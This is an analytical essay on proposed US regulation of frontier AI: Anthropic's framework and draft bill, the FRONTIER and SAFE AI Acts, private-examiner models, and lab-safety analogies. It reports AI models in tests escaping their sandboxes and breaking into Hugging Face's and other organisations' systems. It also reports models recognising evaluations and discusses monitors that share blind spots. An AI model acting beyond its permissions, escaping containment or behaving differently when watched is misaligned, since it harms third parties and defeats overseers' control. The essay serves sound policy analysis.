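| Who decides | The government | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
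| Weight of the outside evaluation | It informs the decision | A finding of significant catastrophic risk is enough for the agency to act | The court owes it no deference |

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model gives amateurs substantial help in making a virus, but nobody knows of any terrorist who plans to use it. Amodei's essay implies that the government should block the model. Under the framework, the agency could seek a remedy once the developer deployed the model, because the evaluator's finding counts as a violation. Under the October bill, the department might well lose in court, because it would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

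The word "imminent" is a bad fit for risks that are unlikely but enormous. In the invented example of a release with a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss outweighed the benefits, yet a judge could reasonably hold that such an unlikely disaster isn't imminent.

The bill would apparently let the department go to court even when the evaluator was satisfied, a power that the framework's cabined discretion would forbid. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the department would make its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim still considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill then before Congress. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The court would have to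 consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

An Anthropic spokesperson first described the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, was explaining it to critics in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that Anthropic wants a court to act quickly in an emergency, much as the law already allows for urgent dangers in a workplace. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, so the government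 should have to pass a real legal test in court, though not one so strict that nobody ever uses the power. He added that the casualty figures came from California law.

Mowshowitz answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He would have the government take the model down first and argue in court later. The FAA can do roughly the same with an emergency order.

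The October draft would make the government go to court before imposing a remedy. Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, having lost two models to an unexplained government directive in June. But its own framework contains a better answer. When a catastrophe looks imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy at once, which would lapse if a court didn't uphold it within a set period. If the government was wrong, the developer would lose a few weeks of revenue.

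The draft would also limit who else could stop a model. Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency and official from suspending one, although Cimino maintains that it does not affect export controls and other national security powers. Hashim adds that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In the framework, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as its own proposals, and the October bill was weaker. Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

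### Can anyone test a model like a wing?

Aircraft certification depends on knowing what the aircraft will do. An airliner has a fixed range of speeds, altitudes and weights, and pilots are instructed to stay within it. The same physics applies in testing and in service. A general-purpose model has no fixed range of tasks, since its users may ask it to write a poem or to find flaws in a power station's software.

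AI engineers also can't do a calculation like the one for the two pumps, because they can't break a model into parts with known failure rates. They can have a second model monitor the first, but if developers trained both on similar data, the two may share a blind spot, and nobody can yet say how often both will fail together.

Even measuring an AI model's capabilities is hard. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic had judged one of the framework's four risks for its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that the risk was very low mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The staff may well have been right, but an aircraft manufacturer that lacked enough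 weights to test a wing's strength couldn't survey its engineers instead.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it didn't mention this. Cars, Amodei's other example, have had the same problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only then. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI regulator could similarly study records of real use. That would help with a model that gives away dangerous information in small amounts, but it could be too late for one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape.

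Some of the framework's risks also involve people who mean harm. Hackers look for a model's weakest safeguard, unlike the wind and metal fatigue that aircraft are certified to withstand. The aircraft that hijackers flew into the World Trade Center in 2001 had nothing wrong with them. Regulators later required stronger cockpit doors, but the main defenses against hijackers are airport screening, intelligence and police work. Certifying an AI model would likewise be, at best, a partial defense against terrorists.

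*Certified Safe* contains the fullest plan for applying this approach to AI, and treats the FAA and the FDA as successful examples of it. The plan would cover only the largest AI projects. Developers would need two main approvals, one before starting a large training run and another before deploying the model. Regulators would continue to monitor the model after deployment. The deployment approval corresponds to aviation's type certificate, and the later monitoring to defect reports and airworthiness directives. The training approval comes earlier than any in aviation, where a manufacturer can build a prototype without approval.

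The paper identifies five difficulties, most of them worse for AI than for aircraft. One is preventing deployment without permission, since a company could quietly use an unapproved model inside its own data centre, while an airline could hardly hide an unapproved airliner. Two others are deciding what a model must demonstrate before release, which is hard without an agreed test for loss of control, and getting reliable results from experiments on the model. The remaining two are filtering out safe models early and keeping the burden on companies low. Aviation regulators manage these two partly by sorting aircraft by weight and number of seats, but the size of a training run is a much rougher guide to danger.

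Amodei could answer that aviation didn't begin with one-in-a-billion calculations either, and that engineers learned from crashes. But even the worst accident in aviation history, a collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. The comparison with aircraft is therefore most useful for AI accidents of about that size, and much less useful for the catastrophes that worry Amodei most.

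### Models that stay inside the company

The framework addresses internal deployment, though one criticism is that it neglects the subject. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as deployment. The six-monthly reports must include "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally", and evaluators must get access to the developer's most capable models, with no exception for unreleased ones.

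The criticism is stronger on timing and enforcement. A developer must publish test results when it makes a model generally available, so a model that stays inside the company could go up to six months before it appeared in a risk report. The reports have to consider the risks from internal use only "as appropriate". The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", but the framework never defines deployment. A company could argue that the word means release to customers, as it plainly does in some passages, and that the agency couldn't restrict how the company's own staff use a model. The framework also has no equivalent of the training gate in *Certified Safe*.

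Aviation law is stricter here. A manufacturer needs a special certificate from the FAA before a prototype's first test flight, and must conduct test flights over open water or sparsely populated areas with little air traffic. An AI equivalent would be a permit to run a new model inside the company, provided it had no open internet connection. Such a rule would have directly addressed the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026.

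Amodei later moved in this direction. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) expanded his principles for legislation to include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. As a precedent for the embedded evaluators, he cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

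## Licensed private examiners, as in finance

Government supervisors work inside American banks, but stockbrokers answer first to a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which a government agency supervises. In 2026 several people proposed an arrangement like FINRA's for frontier AI, partly because the government employs few people who can test a model and can't match AI companies' salaries.

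### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit that writes and enforces rules for firms that trade securities for customers. Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and fees from its more than 3,000 members fund the organisation. Brokers must pass its exams before they can sell most investments.

FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its examiners check, for example, that a firm keeps customers' money separate from its own. FINRA also monitors each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It can fine or expel members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, partly for giving customers misleading information.

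The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" its rules (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A member can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. Courts have required this kind of government oversight because the Constitution limits how far a private group can govern an industry by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator would probably face the same limit if it tried to shut a developer down.

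FINRA has missed some very large frauds. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources told its predecessor that the financier Allen Stanford might be running one, but the scheme lasted until 2009 and took in about $7 billion. The SEC also had warnings and did no better, so it is hard to blame the failure on private regulation.

### The Hassabis and Treasury plans

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, which the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration and other lab leaders, and wanted the body running by the end of the year. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported on a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop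 and the White House was reviewing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The new regulator would have reported to the SEC. Thomas points out that the SEC knows more than anyone about supervising such bodies, but lacks the experts and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats.

Kahn (2026, *A FINRA for AI?*) described the idea as gaining momentum, but neither plan seems to have led to a working body by early December. In September the White House instead signed a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed this deadline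 with the companies, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Hassabis did, and makes the most detailed case for one. A private body could pay a good AI engineer the roughly $1 million a year that Congress won't let a civil servant earn. The president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, couldn't dismiss the governors of a private non-profit. To keep the industry from taking over, Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry governors, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, its government supervisor could write one.

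Thomas also expects companies to want the rules enforced against their rivals. This incentive probably works better among thousands of brokers than it would among about five frontier developers, because five companies can easily work out which rules would be expensive for all of them. The regulatory body would also depend on those companies for much of its technical knowledge, and its examiners would have no check as simple as counting a firm's money, which FINRA's examiners can do.

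### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill would use competing private examiners instead of a single body. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that public sources don't; carrying out a cyberattack, or something like theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

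The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its strictest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which is odd if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Each of these very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the department. To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and the department would have to find the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. The verifier would check whether the developer follows its own safety rules, and whether those rules and its other safeguards are good enough. Smaller developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need only an annual audit of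 whether they follow their own safety rules.

Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. The hypothetical release with a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would fail, because its expected loss of $10 billion exceeds its $5 billion in benefits. If the chance were 0.04%, the expected loss would be $4 billion and the model would pass. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.04%.

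### After a bad assessment

A verifier would report at least every six months to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep a bad report from the department. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do about any weaknesses, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to publish it with redactions.

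The bill itself doesn't require the developer to follow the verifier's advice, but the department's regulations would have to set out when corrective action is mandatory. A developer that refused to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports could be fined up to $1 million a day.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a verifier's report, and wouldn't have to go to court first, which Anthropic's October draft required. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, but could be renewed. A developer that ignored an order could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders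 would be the only way officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a limit that might have ruled out the unexplained directive against Anthropic in June.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could therefore argue that a model which helps amateurs make viruses is a present risk, even if no known terrorist intends to use it. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

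The bill is also stricter than Anthropic's framework on incident reporting. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under the framework, and would have to report any loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The second requirement would probably have covered the escapes of summer 2026.

Developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one with room for a client. The bill would give the department 180 days to write the licensing rules, but it sets no deadline for issuing a licence. This is a serious weakness, because a department that opposed the law could hold up the whole system by licensing nobody.

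### From July to December

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* called the July bill unusually promising. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI praised its "strong auditing provisions". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) suggests. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies".

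Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, as of December, it still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models. The revision also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding their own rules on subjects such as auditing. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, isn't formally a sponsor of the revision, though the two are still talking.

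The December version lacks the binding federal safety standards that ARI and its allies asked for. The MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers, but it would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards.

Leaving the methods to verifiers helps because testing changes quickly, and a verifier can change its plan faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. But if every verifier uses its own tests, a developer has a reason to look for the easiest ones.

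### An evaluator that can't say no

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in early June. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and large developers would also hire independent auditors every year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release whatever it found. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

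An evaluation without a veto can still be useful. A company that released a model after CAISI had warned against it would find that decision hard to defend in court, and OpenAI's blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harms. But Khan notes that the blueprint's single sentence on liability states only a principle, which lawmakers would have to turn into a workable standard. The deadline is a bigger problem, because CAISI is so small that a few releases in the same month might make it miss one.

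Khan's main finding is that most of what OpenAI's plan needs has yet to be built. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and the plan would have CAISI develop them with the companies it evaluates. The plan also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Definitions can take a long time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, Khan writes, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

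The private examiners don't exist yet. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, having the government do the assessments might be faster and would make them more independent. This also seems a good objection to the FRONTIER Act. A market of private examiners makes sense for thousands of brokers or factories, but five labs may not support more than two or three good examiners.

### Who pays the examiner

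Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a bond needed a high credit rating to sell it to cautious investors such as pension funds. The bank chose and paid the rating agency, so it could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. An agency that insisted on a lower rating lost the fee, and the bond often went on sale anyway with a rival's rating.

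According to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and agencies later downgraded 83% of the securities given that rating that year. The conflict of interest doesn't explain all of this, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake they might have made whoever paid them.

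A developer can get a dangerous model passed by shopping around, even if every AI verifier is honest. If three verifiers each have a 30% chance of wrongly passing the model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that tries all three and uses only the best result has about a 66% chance of getting a pass. The FRONTIER Act's simultaneous reports would help, because the department would also see the failing results. They would help less if a developer asked verifiers how they would approach its models before deciding which to hire.

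A verifier with five possible customers also has far more to lose from offending one than an accountant with hundreds. The July bill has some protections against this. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out not to be safe enough, and government auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Rating agencies faced more legal risk than this, at least after the financial crisis: Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings. The immunity is understandable, because no small testing organisation could get insurance against a trillion-dollar disaster, and few would take the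 work without protection. But it means a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

### Three cures

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

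The experiment combined random assignment, pooled funding and repeated checks, so it can't show how much each contributed. The design would also be harder to copy for AI, because the right answer when examining a frontier model is often unknown, whereas a second team can easily measure smoke from the same chimney.

Random assignment stops a developer from picking the most lenient verifier. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board choose which credit rating agency would rate mortgage securities and similar products. The final law instead called for an SEC study of the idea, and the SEC never put it into practice. Random assignment would help less with only two or three verifiers, because each verifier would soon know every developer, and its staff might hope to work for one of those developers.

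If verifiers are paid from a pooled fund, their income doesn't depend on satisfying a particular client. Thomas proposes funding a FINRA-style AI body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would spread the cost well beyond the five or so developers, and the same levy could pay licensed verifiers. Someone would still have to set the verifiers' fees, and verifiers who earned the same whatever they found might not look very hard.

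Published ratings could give examiners a reason to be rigorous. A board that Congress created after the Enron scandal already does something similar for American accounting firms, inspecting their audits and publishing the results. In its 2023 inspections, it concluded that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed, though it deliberately picks riskier ones. But companies still choose their own auditors, and if AI developers could likewise choose their examiners, a developer that wanted an easy one could use the ratings to find it. Ratings would work better if the government used them to decide which examiners got the work, as Anthropic has suggested.

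Rating AI verifiers fairly would be difficult because catastrophes are rare. If one model in a thousand would cause a disaster, a verifier that passed every model without testing any would be right 99.9% of the time. The government could instead plant a hidden flaw in a model and see which verifiers found it. It could also repeat some of their tests, and the July bill would let the department order a second assessment to check the first. Either approach would require skilled testers inside the government, and the shortage of such people is a major argument for using private examiners.

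## Laboratory and nuclear safety rules for AI development

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models stuck on their tasks got onto the internet without permission and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

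Nobody was hurt, but the models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They could also have changed its private source code, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to the public models and datasets that other developers download. OpenAI (2026) found that the models had also entered four accounts on other services.

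Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face told law enforcement and announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company admitted its part two days later. In late May, one of its teams had seen a model reach the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was. A duty to report near misses might have led to an investigation several weeks before the attack.

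Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

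A regulator that checked models only before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the regulator would not have seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already available to the public, but OpenAI was testing it without the safeguards in the public version. To prevent this kind of harm, a rule has to cover what a company does in its laboratory.

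### How other fields regulate dangerous experiments

In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work. Nine people fell ill, and one researcher's mother died. A drug regulator could not have prevented this, because the institute wasn't selling a product.

American biologists sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels, described in a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 3 is for germs that spread through the air and can kill, such as tuberculosis bacteria, and requires double doors and air that flows inward. At level 4, which covers Ebola, researchers wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The level depends on the experiment as well as the germ, so growing a large quantity of a germ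 may need a higher level than testing a blood sample for it. The manual is only guidance, but federal law requires registration, background checks and inspections for work with certain especially dangerous germs and toxins.

In 1974, soon after biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on some of this work until they understood the danger. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of it could resume with precautions. The NIH issued guidelines on this "recombinant DNA" research in 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments and set containment rules for the rest, with stricter rules for those judged riskier. Local committees reviewed the work, and an institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH grants.

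Some of the containment was biological. For certain experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do little damage. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in its hacking test, removing safeguards from very capable models and relying on the test environment to contain them. Removing safeguards is hard to avoid when a test is meant to find the most a model can do, but it means the containment has to be much better.

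Rules for risky pathogen research have worked less well. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government paused funding for some such experiments in 2014. From 2017 a federal panel reviewed proposals for research that might create a pandemic virus before the health department funded them, but it received only a handful, partly because the funding agencies chose which ones to send. President Trump paused funding again in May 2025 and ordered a stricter policy. If AI companies decided which of their own tests were dangerous enough to need a review, a regulator would probably see very few of them.

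The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, according to how far the harm from an accident could spread. The harm would stay close to the source in category 3, could affect more of the site in category 2 and could reach the public outside in category 1. The category depends largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in category 3, and 900 grams put it in category 2. Operators in all three categories need a written safety analysis that the department has approved.

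The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates commercial reactors and has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They can go almost anywhere in a plant without notice, and they must move to another plant after some years so that they don't get too close to the staff. Inspectors still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant.

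### Protocols for AI research

MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (October 2026) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI experiments directly. It starts from the fact that developers can't guarantee a model will do what they intend. Better isolation might have contained OpenAI's models, and MacCarthy and Beier blame the company for not using it and for giving the models all the time and computing power they needed to get out. But they think a sufficiently capable model might escape even the best isolation now possible. The obvious answer is to put off the most dangerous experiments until the controls improve.

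Competition makes it difficult for AI companies to wait. If one company waits while another races ahead, it may lose for good, so each goes ahead even though all would be safer if everyone waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. MacCarthy and Beier trace it to the founding of OpenAI, when Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They conclude that policymakers should oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

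One attraction of this argument is that it requires only that a company damaged another company's property in a badly run experiment. It doesn't depend on the risk of human extinction, a subject MacCarthy and Beier think distracted the media after the summer's incidents. Even without a theory of superintelligence, a protocol for hacking tests could limit the time a model gets on a task, require someone to watch it, and keep the machines physically disconnected from the internet.

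If no isolation is completely reliable, a protocol must either ban some tests or accept some risk of escape. A ban could deprive developers and governments of tests like OpenAI's, which are how they learn that a model is dangerous. Virologists have had the same dispute about H5N1 for fifteen years, with some saying that altering the virus helps the world prepare for a pandemic and others saying that it could start one.

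### The November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American document published in November 2026 with no named author, would put AI under rules like those for nuclear material and deadly germs. It does not mention the SAFE AI Act, a bill whose outline came out the same month, although both would place federal examiners inside AI companies.

The proposal's first element is a public scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The scale is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories and the CDC's biosafety levels, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The department's national laboratories would develop it with NIST, the federal standards agency, and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

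The second element is a team of federal examiners in each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to its facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. The framework cites nuclear plants and banks as precedents, along with the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. The examiners would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or the content of a model's answers.

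Such a team would have had a fair chance of hearing about the escape in May. An evaluator who arrived for a few weeks before a release would probably have missed it. But the framework is vague about what examiners could do next. The penalties it describes are for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, where a company that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability. It doesn't explain who could order an ordinary developer to stop an experiment, whereas an NRC inspector who finds a serious problem works for an agency that can shut the reactor down.

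### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would fill much of that gap. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released its outline on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December. Two days after OpenAI's announcement that summer, House members had already responded with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

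Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states pass stronger laws.

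The Act's liability rule for unintended actions closely fits the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack or had been careless. Its chief executive has said he strongly believes there was no malicious intent.

Under the bill's most unusual part, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, and they consider the bill the strongest of the three before Congress.

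They also think the bill's biggest problem is its timetable. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027, they would apply from the autumn of 2028. Frontier models go out of date so quickly that many of those in use when the bill passed would be gone before its main rules applied. Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI is so small that it would first have to hire and train evaluators. Incident reporting needs far fewer people and could start much sooner.

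### Before a training run begins

A regulator could also step in before a model exists. Four senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier models, according to the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) works out how such oversight might develop in stages.

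Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, which might take the form of a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already have to write these. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. To catch secret runs, auditors would get anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips. A company that refused to cooperate could lose access to the best chips.

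Belfield thinks such rules would affect few companies, because only five to ten can afford a frontier training run, and each does one or two a year. The approach assumes that capability will keep depending on huge amounts of training computation. That assumption seems reasonable for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule based on the size of the training run would probably have covered it, whatever OpenAI planned to do with it afterwards.

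An assessment written before training would still have missed the problem. When OpenAI reviewed one of the prototype's training runs, it found that the model had probed the limits of its environment more and more often as training continued. Belfield also wants independent evaluations throughout training, which would have had a better chance of catching this.

Other proposals would not restrict training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* follows an imaginary company, Unicorn AI, through a year under the group's proposed rules. Unicorn needs no permission to train a model but must give 45 days' notice before using it internally. Federal specialists then have 30 days to test it, and if they find no problems, the company can go ahead. In the story, they find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn thought, and internal use stops for a few weeks while the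 company adds safeguards.

A check before internal use is attractive for a finished model, but it could have come too late for OpenAI's models, which first reached the internet during training and attacked Hugging Face during a test. The federal specialists' tests would also be dangerous, since they would run the model without its safeguards in an isolated environment, much as OpenAI did. They would need at least as strict a protocol as the company would. The scenario's best protection against an accident in training is the team of 10 to 12 examiners who work at Unicorn all year and know about the model months before the formal notice.

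### Slowing down without a law

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This is in effect a short version of the internal waiting period in the Unicorn story, but Anthropic can drop it at any time.

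Anthropic's six-week delay will do little to slow AI as a whole, because its smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The extra security work could still make that model harder to steal or safer to train, which is the delay's stated purpose. The forecast is therefore better evidence against relying on one company's restraint than against the delay itself.

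Companies also change their voluntary rules. Anthropic (2023) modelled the safety levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on biosafety levels and has revised the policy many times since. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but Anthropic does not need anyone outside the company to agree to the changes.

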